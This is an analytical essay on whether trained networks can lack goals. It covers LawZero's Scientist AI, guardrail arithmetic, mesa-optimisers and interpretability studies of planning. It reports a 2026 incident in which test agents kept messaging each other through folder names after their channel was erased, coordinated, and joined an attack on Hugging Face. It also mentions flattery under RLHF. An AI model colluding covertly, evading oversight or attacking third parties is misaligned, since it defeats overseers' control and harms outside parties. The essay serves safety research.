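# What It Means to Claim That a Trained Neural Network Has No Goals

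## The claim and where it comes from

Most artificial intelligence now in use relies on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that get their behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. People who work on AI safety worry particularly about networks that pursue goals their makers never chose, because a capable system with its own goals has reason to resist correction. One proposed solution is a network that only predicts how likely a statement is to be true, so that its makers would have no hostile purpose to guard against. This proposal depends mainly on the claim that the network has no goals.

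The best-known current version of the claim comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025. LawZero's research page describes its planned system as having "no hidden goals or preferences". When the organisation launched, Bengio told The Guardian that one could in theory imagine machines with "no self, no goal for themselves", as quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He later told Fortune that he was now convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals or agendas, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

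### Training objectives and goals

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. How it does this depends on its weights, adjustable numbers of which a large network has billions. During training, a separate program feeds the network an example, scores the output, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this with many more examples. The score is called the training objective, or loss, and lower is better.

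For networks that output probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. Suppose the network gives rain a probability of 0.8. The loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22, if it rains, and −ln 0.2, about 1.61, if it stays dry. Over many days, the forecast with the lowest average loss is the true frequency of rain given the information the network had.

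Nothing in the training procedure makes such a network want a low loss, just as optimising a bridge for low weight does not make the bridge want to be light. The training program computes the loss outside the network, and nobody needs to compute it once training stops.

The reverse inference, that a network has no goals because its loss looks harmless, is no better. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are typically trained in two stages. Pretraining teaches them to imitate human writing. Reinforcement learning then adjusts them by trial and error, making behaviour that scored well more likely. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post, Bengio points out that the rewards serve only to adjust the network, yet the finished system keeps behaving as if more rewards were coming. He offers this as an as-if description, as when people say a plant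 seeks sunlight, and makes no claim about consciousness.

A network may also learn something other than what training rewarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour during training and testing but unintended behaviour in use. For example, a robot rewarded for reaching the exit in mazes whose exits are all green may learn to head for green things, and nobody will notice until an exit is red. So the loss explains how training arrived at the weights, but whether those weights amount to a goal needs a separate argument.

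### Predictors and posteriors

A Predictor is a trained network that takes a question and returns a probability for the answer. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write Q(y | x) for the probability that the Predictor Q gives to a statement y in a context x. Their Predictor is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory from one question to the next.

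The training target for this Predictor is a Bayesian posterior, the result of updating prior beliefs on data. The calculation starts with a large set of theories, each with a prior weight that falls exponentially with the theory's length. In the simplest version, the weight halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. Multiplying each weight by the probability that the theory gave to the observed data, then rescaling the weights to sum to one, gives the posterior over theories. The answer to a question is the average of the theories' answers, weighted by this posterior.

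Suppose there are only two theories, A and B. A is three bits shorter than B, so it starts with eight times the weight. The data are sixteen times more probable under B, so B ends up with twice the weight of A, or two thirds against one third. If an event has probability 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B, its posterior probability is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5.

The appeal of that arithmetic is that no term in it represents what anyone would like to happen. In the formal paper, Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when the Predictor's answers equal the posterior. Each question then has one right number, so a perfect Predictor could not choose an answer for its effects. They grant that a real network only approximates this. By "honest" they mean that the prior, the class of models and the data determine the answer, with no influence from a preference about what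 the answer will cause. An honest Predictor can still be mistaken, because the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is bad.

### The Scientist AI proposal

In a February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argued, without equations, that the leading companies' push to build agents (systems that plan and act on their own) risks an irreversible loss of human control. They proposed a non-agentic system, the Scientist AI, that could supply many of the same benefits. It would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, with an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. It could help human scientists and safety researchers, and serve as a guardrail on other AI systems by estimating the chance of harm from a proposed action and blocking the action if the estimate is too high.

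Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to pursue the idea. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports $40 million from philanthropic backers, while TRT World reports $30 million. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared the planned system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. That comparison captures much of the intuition behind the project. A network that predicts schemers well must contain a lot of knowledge about scheming, and the proposal depends on that knowledge not leading the network itself to scheme.

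The idea next appeared in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview that Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues published in March 2026. They divided the system into an estimator of probabilities, which must be neutral, and a generator of hypotheses, which need not be, because the estimator checks the generator's output. They also argued that a network is very unlikely to have a coherent goal when training starts, because its weights are random and holding to a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices. The target of training has no preferences either, but the network might acquire a goal by accident on the way there. They therefore proposed removing from training any signal about what the estimates bring about in the world, a property they call consequence invariance.

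The formal paper followed in July 2026. Its main result is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, bounds the probability of training a dangerous Predictor. The accompanying press release, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes an AI that predicts the truth "without pursuing goals of its own". The paper's claim is narrower. It covers only one component, the Predictor, and does not cover misuse or the safety of any agent built on it. If the whole system has to take actions, ordinary code around the Predictor carries them out.

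### Implicit agency

The formal paper aims to remove a danger it calls implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify and perhaps cannot detect from the system's answers. Bengio and colleagues attribute this behaviour to two features of current training.

One is imitation. People write to persuade, sell things, or get out of trouble, and a network that learns to continue their text learns the patterns by which they pursue those ends. According to the 2025 paper, a prompt tends to evoke a particular kind of person. The network may infer that such a person would have a certain goal and then produce words that serve it, even though the prompt never mentioned it.

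The other is reward for effects. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge a network's answers, and training makes the well-rated ones more common. This selects answers for their effect on the rater's mind. A true answer can have the desired effect, but flattery often rates well too, which is one reason chatbots tell people what they want to hear.

LawZero has a remedy for each. To counter imitation, it would rewrite the training data to attribute each claim to its source. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this source stated that the Earth is flat", leaving the Predictor to infer the Earth's shape. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if someone flooded the internet with the claim, the network would mainly learn more about the people who make it. To counter reward for effects, LawZero proposes consequence invariance.

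These two sources may not be the only ones. The formal paper considers whether training might produce an inner optimiser, a search process inside the network that pursues something the loss never rewarded. It argues that a harmful one would have to distort many predictions in a coordinated way and that such networks are rare, but it does not show that they cannot occur. A system that can do nothing except answer also still affects the world through its answers. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that an AI which maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might succeed by making the world more predictable. An accuracy objective can therefore be harmless or worrying, depending on whether the system takes the world as given or tries to change it.

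### Three pillars of agency

Both the 2025 paper and the March 2026 overview divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions a system can take. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. The extreme case in the 2025 paper is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Intelligence, the second pillar, covers acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it.

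Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that leads to them. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a goal-directed agent "breaks an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. On their account, a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into classes) has no such preference if it is trained on the ordinary logarithmic loss, but it does have one if its designers give one class double weight. If the true chance of the favoured class is 0.2, the doubling raises the classifier's best output from 0.2 to one third. It seems odd to group this with a chess engine's pursuit of checkmate, since the classifier takes no steps to bring the favoured class about. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree makes the grouping less odd, but it doesn't establish how far apart the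 two cases are.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues claimed that the dangers they describe require all three pillars (intelligence, affordances and goals), so removing any one would deal with most of the risk of losing control. Their design keeps intelligence but, for deliberate redundancy, both restricts affordances and tries to do without goals. Their texts differ in how strongly they claim that goals are absent. In the 2025 paper, the proposal "eliminates" goal-directedness. In the March 2026 overview, it has "a marked lack" of it, and in the formal paper, the Predictor is "highly unlikely" to develop preferences at all. Evidence that supports the last claim might fall well short of supporting the first.

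### What the sentence leaves open

The claim that a trained network has no goals is surprisingly hard to interpret. Suppose a developer makes this claim about a network that forecasts whether a bank will fail, and a newspaper publishes the forecast. If the forecast frightens depositors enough, they withdraw their money, and a bank that would have survived may fail.

She may be talking about the network alone, or about the network together with the program that decides which banks to ask about and when to release an answer. The difference matters because a goal can enter through the surrounding code. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictive model, but the software around it can easily make it goal-directed. If the bank program releases only the forecasts that will attract readers, a finding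 that the network has no goals does not extend to the whole product.

The word "goal" is also unsettled. She could be making a structural claim, that the network contains no objective that it represents and uses. Or she could mean that nothing selects the forecasts for their effects. On that causal reading, a high forecast must result from the bank's weak accounts, and never from the fact that publishing it would cause the failure that makes it accurate. She could also mean that attributing goals to the network does not help anyone predict its output. This reading draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. One reading can be true while another is false. For example, a network with no stored objective might still give forecasts that training favoured because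 publication made them come true.

Someone may object that the discussion is confused because software cannot have goals and only its operators do. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) agrees about calculators and compilers but finds the objection less and less useful for AI agents, whose behaviour people already describe and predict by what the agents are trying to do. He wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether a system has any, and to show when it has none. It seems right to ask the same of the developer, whichever reading she prefers.

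Her claim also needs to specify which inputs it covers. It might cover the inputs she tried, the inputs she expects in use, or any input at all, and her evidence may support one of these but not the others. For example, she may have tested the network on old bank failures, where no forecast could change the outcome. A network that skewed its forecasts only when they were likely to be published would pass all of those tests.

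Goal-directedness comes in degrees, so saying that a network has no goals is a strong claim. Levine puts a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, on the same scale as a chess engine that plans many moves ahead. The formal safety argument does not require zero goal-directedness either, only that training will rarely produce a Predictor above a threshold for harm. If the developer means that her network's goal-directedness is low enough, she has to say how low, and for what use. In a published bank forecast, a small but consistent bias towards alarm could start a run.

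## Which system the claim is about

A developer who says her bank forecaster has no goals could mean any of at least six systems, each containing the one before it.

| System | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The weights | A fixed rule that gives an output for every possible input |
| One forward pass | The computation that turns one input into one output |
| The network in a loop | Earlier outputs that become part of later inputs |
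| The network with its Scaffold and tools | Code that decides what to ask, what to release and what to do |
| Many copies | The same rule at work in many places, perhaps with messages between them |
| The system with its users and retraining | People who act on the outputs and decide which version to keep |

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, treat system boundaries as relative. A model and its controls may be the whole system being assured at one level and a component of a larger system at the next.

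### From the weights to a single answer

A file of weights on a disk does nothing, so saying it has a goal can only mean that the function it defines would favour some outcome if somebody ran it. That is still a real property. Suppose the forecaster adds five percentage points to the failure probability of every bank that competes with a certain lender. Nobody could tell from one forecast, because a biased 12% looks like any other 12%. The bias exists only in the pattern of forecasts across inputs, which is a property of the weights.

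A forward pass adds a process to the input-output function. During the pass, the network could in principle generate several possible answers, estimate what each would bring about, and output the one with the preferred result. A gigantic lookup table with identical answers would have the same bias without any such search. The function alone doesn't reveal how the network computes it, so a structural claim has to be about the pass. The pass is also short, and once it ends, only its output can remain, and only if something outside the network stores it.

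### Text models and the characters they write

Running a network in a loop changes this. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, fragment of a word). A small program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The weights stay fixed, but the growing text acts as a memory, so a plan in the second sentence can affect the tenth.

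As a model of text, the network need not prefer anything, since pretraining scores its predictions of a weak letter and a persuasive one in the same way. Yet Fornasiere and colleagues note that text sampled from such a model often behaves like an agent, because the humans it imitates are agents. Suppose the prompt opens a letter from a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit. A likely continuation cites the lease, sets a deadline and mentions the small claims court. Each word is there because such letters tend to contain it, but the whole letter is a competent attempt to get the money back. If a program sends the letter and feeds the landlord's replies to the network, the letters it generates next continue that attempt.

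Many researchers call the network a simulator and the tenant a simulacrum. *Heads or Tails* (2025) defines a simulacrum as a likeness of some real or imagined system that appears to an observer, and proposes a formal way to state disagreements about what language models can simulate. It uses one causal model of the simulator, another of the thing simulated, and a translation between their states. Running the simulator forward and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then running the model of the thing simulated. In the letter's case, if the prompt changed so that the tenant wanted to stay in the flat, the letter should change as a real tenant's would, so it is not enough for the text to sound determined.

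The network also need not settle on one character. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes a language model as maintaining a distribution over possible characters throughout a conversation. Suppose a prompt leaves a 70% chance that the speaker is an impartial adviser and a 30% chance that the speaker is a salesman. The program then randomly draws a phrase that a salesman is three times as likely to use as an adviser. The salesman's share rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%, and a second such phrase takes it to 79%. This shift depended on the random draws, so another run from the same prompt might have produced the adviser. A finding that the weights favour no outcome is therefore little evidence about what the character in a particular conversation will pursue.

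Chatbots complicate this picture because their makers train them further. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it sensible to attribute goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but are wary of attributing goals to the network itself. Anthropic's shorter account, *persona selection model*, describes the Assistant as pure roleplay before the later training.

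Marks and colleagues cite a case in which someone wrote the start of a sentence about a secret goal into Claude Opus 4's reasoning, and the network finished it with "making paperclips", the stock ambition of rogue AI in stories. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged that goal. They also discuss an experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training a network to write insecure code led it to express a wish to harm people. The effect goes away if the training prompts ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but it suggests a malicious author only when nobody asked for it.

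But it remains unclear whether all the agency is in the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues contrast two extreme views. On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has purposes of its own and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. On the "operating system" view, the network simulates the Assistant without having any goals itself. They don't claim to know which view is closer to the truth. They also warn that current methods for looking inside networks may be better at finding what a network learned in pretraining than what it learned later, which would bias the evidence towards their own account.

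Some evidence suggests that the network contributes something to its characters. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models play characters from 40 stories. At each of 3,846 decision points, they compared the character's action with what the same model produced without the assigned persona. In about three-quarters of these choices, the model's default action was one the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the default was more cautious, and the replayed stories tended to become flatter and cooler, leaving their tensions unresolved. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the network is a perfectly neutral simulator. However, the caution might belong to a default character that remains when the assigned persona is removed, and the comparison can't distinguish that from a disposition of the network itself. It would be premature for a developer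 to argue that the network has no goals because the goals belong to the character.

### The parts of the Scientist AI

Unlike a chatbot, LawZero's Predictor returns a probability rather than text, so its answers don't come from a character. But Bengio and colleagues use the name "the Predictor" both for a direct answer from the network and for a slower answer that averages over hypotheses, so it is not a single system in the sense of the table. A trained component called the Explainer proposes the hypotheses, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true.

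Suppose someone asks whether a software patch will interrupt an essential service, and the direct answer is a probability of 0.02. The Explainer proposes the hypothesis that the patch restarts the database. The Predictor gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.1, and gives an interruption a probability of 0.5 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false. The combined answer is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059, almost three times the direct answer.

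If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the direct answer would also have been 0.059, and the choice of hypothesis could not have affected it. A real network is not perfectly consistent, so an Explainer that kept raising reassuring hypotheses could push the answer down. The Predictor can catch false hypotheses when it checks the Explainer, but it doesn't supply those the Explainer never raises. LawZero's main protection is a training objective that penalises inconsistency, which should shrink the problem as training improves. In the meantime, anyone claiming that the Predictor has no goals should specify whether the claim also covers the Explainer.

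The Scaffold is the code that calls the Predictor and determines what to do with its answers. One of its tools, the Guardrail, is itself a Predictor. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Guardrail to estimate the probability of a named harmful event if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold amount.

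Suppose the harmful event in the bank example is a run on the bank, and the Predictor gives it a probability of 0.05 if the forecast appears and 0.02 if it does not. The forecast raises the log-odds of a run from −3.89 to −2.94, an increase of 0.95. This exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the newspaper gets no forecast.

Bengio and colleagues call this guarded Predictor "intentionally consequence-sensitive", but maintain that the Predictor inside it is not. The two statements are consistent because they are about different systems. The Predictor supplies 0.05 and 0.02 whether or not anyone wants a run. The preference against runs is in the comparison and the threshold, which people wrote and can read. Similarly, the thermometer in a thermostat gives the same reading whatever temperature the owner would like. If an electrician reversed the wiring so that the heater came on when the room was warm,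 the thermometer would still give the same readings, but the thermostat would drive the room away from the set temperature.

This argument shows how the Predictor could lack a preference while the guarded system has one, but concluding that a trained Predictor does lack one requires separate evidence.

The Predictor can also easily be used to build something much more goal-directed than a Guardrail. Suppose a company's program lists a thousand possible actions, asks the Predictor how likely each is to raise sales, and carries out the one rated most likely. Neither the Predictor nor the routine that picks the highest number favours sales, but together they pursue sales about as skilfully as the Predictor predicts. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic when its Predictor is not.

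Fornasiere and colleagues suggest limiting public access. Users could ask only factual questions and could not ask how agents would behave, and another instance of the system would screen their queries for harm. The ban on questions about agents would stop someone from asking what an expert fraudster would do next and then doing it, but only the screening for harm could stop the sales program, whose questions are all about the effects of actions.

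Conversely, a system with no goal can contain a detailed model of something that has one. A Predictor that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the fraudster forging an invoice isn't helping him forge it. Bengio and colleagues argue that the ideal posterior can include malicious agents among its explanations without being malicious, because updating on data gives it no objective for its own answers. They add that if a hidden malicious agent became the leading explanation of the data, the predicted probability of harm should rise and the Guardrail should withhold more. Both arguments are about the exact posterior. In a trained approximation, the model of the fraudster might affect answers that have nothing to do with him.

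The Guardrail leaves other gaps in the safety case for the whole system. It tests each release separately, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable releases could add up to a harmful sequence. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and fifty forecasts each raise the log-odds of a bank run by 0.09. The Guardrail passes all of them, but if the increases simply add, a run that began with a probability of 0.001 ends up at about 0.08. The safety argument therefore needs a separate assumption that a perfectly honest Predictor behind the Guardrail would stay within an overall limit, and a real deployment would have to check this. The argument also treats withholding a forecast as the cautious option, which may be wrong here. If the bank is going to fail anyway, depositors could be worse off without the warning.

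### Coordination without memory

The Predictor is stateless, which makes some schemes much harder for it. It has nowhere to store what happened, so it can't wait for the right moment or keep its account consistent from one day to the next. Bengio and colleagues count this as a mitigation in addition to their main argument.

Statelessness offers less protection if each query includes a record of earlier ones. A stateless language model can carry on a long conversation because the program around it supplies the whole transcript each time. Likewise, the context that LawZero's Scaffold gives the Predictor for its harm estimates may include a history of past queries. The protection then depends on whether the complete system keeps records, which it can do even if the Predictor is stateless.

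Identical copies of a network don't need shared memory or messages to act alike. Two clerks who work from the same faulty table of interest rates will make matching errors without ever speaking. Similarly, if a network's weights lead it to underrate one kind of harm, every copy will underrate it in every conversation. The copies could even divide up work if their queries differ in a way that a fixed rule can respond to.

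This greatly affects how unlikely coordinated failure is. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose Guardrail would have to wrongly pass 100 responses to each of 100 users for all of them to be seriously harmed. If one in a hundred comparable Predictors made any given error of this kind, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20000. They say that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

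But the fraction is that small almost entirely because the errors are assumed to be independent. If one in a million comparable Predictors had a single habit of underrating slow psychological harm, strong enough to produce every one of those errors, the fraction would be at least one in a million. That is still small, but it is larger than the independent figure by a factor with almost 20,000 digits. A second copy of the same Predictor would be little use as a check, because it would have the same habit. LawZero replies that training must include questions about harm, so such a habit would raise the loss, and that nothing in training rewards the habit for its effects. LawZero's case therefore depends little on statelessness and mostly on how rare shared habits are, which nobody has measured for a Predictor of this kind.

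The system can also include messages between copies of a network. Lu and Bengio describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI tested agents on cybersecurity challenges that each agent was supposed to attempt alone. The agents found they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, but the agents resumed by writing messages in folder names. In all, some 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group.

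These agents already had tasks to pursue, so the incident is not an example of parts without goals forming a whole that has one. But the group had a continuity that no single session had and a division of labour that nobody assigned. A Predictor that only returns probabilities can't name folders, but its published answers could still appear in the context of later queries. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of several interacting Predictors to future work.

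### Users and retraining

The widest system includes the people who use the network and those who replace it. In this system, a preference can arise from selection between versions of the network, even if no single version has one. LawZero's design is meant to prevent this. Each training run uses a fixed dataset, and the consequences of earlier answers may enter a later run only as ordinary records of what happened. Bengio and colleagues also rule out using results from deployment to select future Predictors.

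That last condition is a rule for an organisation, and its customers may not follow it. Suppose the newspaper licenses forecasters from two suppliers, neither of which used any information about readers in training, and each year renews the one that brings in more readers. If alarming forecasts sell papers, the newspaper will tend to keep the more alarmist forecaster, even though its supplier can truthfully say that nobody trained it to alarm anyone.

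## No objective represented inside the network

The structural claim is that a network contains no objective that it represents and uses. Whether this is true depends on what counts as using an objective. As a starting point, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A route planner is an optimiser in this sense because it compares routes by travel time and picks the fastest, and it could not choose between them without calculating travel time.

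Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the designer did the searching for a good shape. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights for ones with low loss. If it finds weights that make the network run its own search, the network is also an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. As with goal misgeneralisation, the network's objective may differ from the loss.

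They distinguish this internal objective from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer by watching the system. Arguably every system has a behavioural objective. A bottle cap perfectly optimises an objective that gives one point for doing exactly what the cap does and zero for anything else. So showing that a network's behaviour fits some objective doesn't show that the network contains one. Hubinger told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that optimisation is notoriously difficult to define, and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as a rival to his own mechanistic definition.

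In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they don't know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an objective. A network might store a target value and output whatever correction brings a reading closer to it without comparing options, in which case it would represent an objective but do no search. A developer who makes the structural claim should therefore say whether she is ruling out only search or also simpler uses of an objective. The wider claim is harder to establish but closer to what most people would understand by "no goals".

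### Finding information and showing that the network uses it

Researchers look for an objective in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Suppose the developer worries that her bank forecaster favours forecasts that many people will read. She can train a probe, a small separate classifier, to estimate likely readership from the forecaster's activations. If the probe succeeds, readership is decodable, but that is weak evidence of a goal. Famous banks tend to be large, and an unbiased forecast also depends on a bank's size, so the probe could succeed even if the forecaster had no such goal.

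Activation patching is a stronger test. A researcher takes two inputs that differ only in whether a newspaper will publish the network's forecast of a bank's failure risk, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the forecast changes. If it does, the network causally uses the information about publication. This still doesn't establish an objective, because publicity can make a bank more likely to fail, so an accurate forecast would take it into account.

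An objective should also play the same role across contexts. If the network's objective is to attract readers, information about readers should raise its forecasts where alarm attracts them and lower its forecasts where reassurance does, for insurers as well as banks. A fixed habit of giving famous banks higher forecasts would raise those forecasts in both cases.

### Traces of training

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) was an early attempt to detect goal-directedness from activations. Xu and Rivera assumed that sparse rewards, which depend on only a few states or steps, tend to produce more goal-directed behaviour because earning them requires looking further ahead. Their measure divides the likelihood of a given policy under a more goal-directed way of generating policies by its likelihood under a less goal-directed one. If both ways are equally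 common beforehand and a classifier gives the first a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

One experiment used versions of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on maths problems. In one version, the loss covered a single random token (word fragment) in each text, and in another it covered every token. A classifier trained to distinguish the two versions by their activations could still do so when tested on models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It placed models trained on ten tokens per text between the two.

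The result suggests that the density of the training signal leaves a trace in the activations, but it is much less clear that this trace has anything to do with goals. Scoring one fragment of a maths solution doesn't obviously give a network an objective, and the classifier doesn't show what the objective would be.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to looking for a goal inside the network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained a second classifier to recognise the task from the raw weights. It did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can do the same job. For example, in a network with ten interchangeable hidden units, renumbering the units gives 3,628,800 different lists of weights that compute the same function.

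But this experiment can't support such a broad conclusion. Most probes read activations, which may be easier to interpret than weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers may have been the wrong kind. It is also a stretch to say that a network that separates two clusters of points has the goal of separating them.

### A goal square in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a more specific goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, move through grids one step at a time to reach a goal square. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open floor to a maze, and the prompt described the whole grid.

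They probed the activations just before the model began its written reasoning. One probe classified the squares as wall, open floor, agent or goal with about 70% accuracy. It recognised between 83% and 99% of the goal squares, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as goals too. The model's mistakes made some sense given these blurred maps, since on average 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one.

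Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves together. Using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, it got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It got the first five moves all right at most 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing, and that result came from activations recorded before the reasoning. The activations therefore contain some information about a plan, but little about its later steps.

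The causal evidence is weaker. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. Patching single layers at the positions they had probed didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to editing the grid in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the structures they decoded cause the behaviour.

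Another reason for caution is that the prompt stated where the goal was, so a network that merely recorded the grid would also pass the test for decoding the goal's location. Some of the agent's behaviour also suggests that the stated goal wasn't the only influence. When the grid contained a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

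### Words chosen in advance

Rhyming couplets allow a better causal test, because the end of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave language models from three families the first line of a couplet and examined the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe one token later.

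The researchers then patched in activations from a first line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break switched the second line to the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although a probe could decode the rhyme there. Those two models drew the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead, and patching that word switched the rhyme in up to 74% of completions in Qwen and 86% in Llama. Someone relying on the probe would have wrongly concluded that Qwen and Llama, like Gemma, used a plan stored at the line break.

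Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a higher standard for planning. They point out that if a network always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its later outputs, but the task needs no plan. They define planning as having a representation of a future word that causes the network both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces "accountant".

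Researchers studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using auxiliary networks to break the activations into features that ideally each respond to one concept. The two smallest models always produced "a", while the largest usually produced "an" where it was correct. Features for the planned word, such as "accountant", were active before the model produced the article. Switching them off made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had failed to produce it. This is good evidence of planning, although the plan extends only a couple of words ahead.

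The same models planned much less in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen altered the rhyme features and got the larger models to produce a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it didn't suit the new rhyme any better. They contrast this with Lindsey and colleagues' earlier finding that a representation of "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shaped the line that ended with that word. Qwen-3 also used different mechanisms to choose an article and to complete a couplet. This looks more like a collection of separately learned skills than a general planner that could serve any objective. But the models were small by current standards, and planning increased with size.

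A planned word is a goal only in a weak sense. Anticipating "accountant" helps a network predict the next word of ordinary text, so a network trained only to predict would learn to do it. If the developer denies that her network represents any target, evidence of such planning could refute her. She would do better to deny only that it represents an objective about how its outputs affect the world.

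### Look-ahead in chess

Some of the best evidence of learned look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single forward pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

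"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports experiments on Leela, which keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers patched one square at a time, replacing its activations with those from a slightly altered position. The effect was unusually large at the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. In one layer, patching this square lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the squares where the researchers expected an effect, patching the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by an average of only 0.55. A probe could also predict where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

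Leela therefore represents future moves and uses them, at least in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines of play, so they haven't shown that it searches in Hubinger's sense. Other networks may also have learned to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes experiments that altered the internal plans of an agent playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

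Even when a network has an algorithm for finding good moves, it may not output the move the algorithm finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the chess network Leela would have played at each layer if the later layers had contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer pointed to the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. Look-ahead worked much as usual in these puzzles, but the last layers shifted towards safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counter this shift, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

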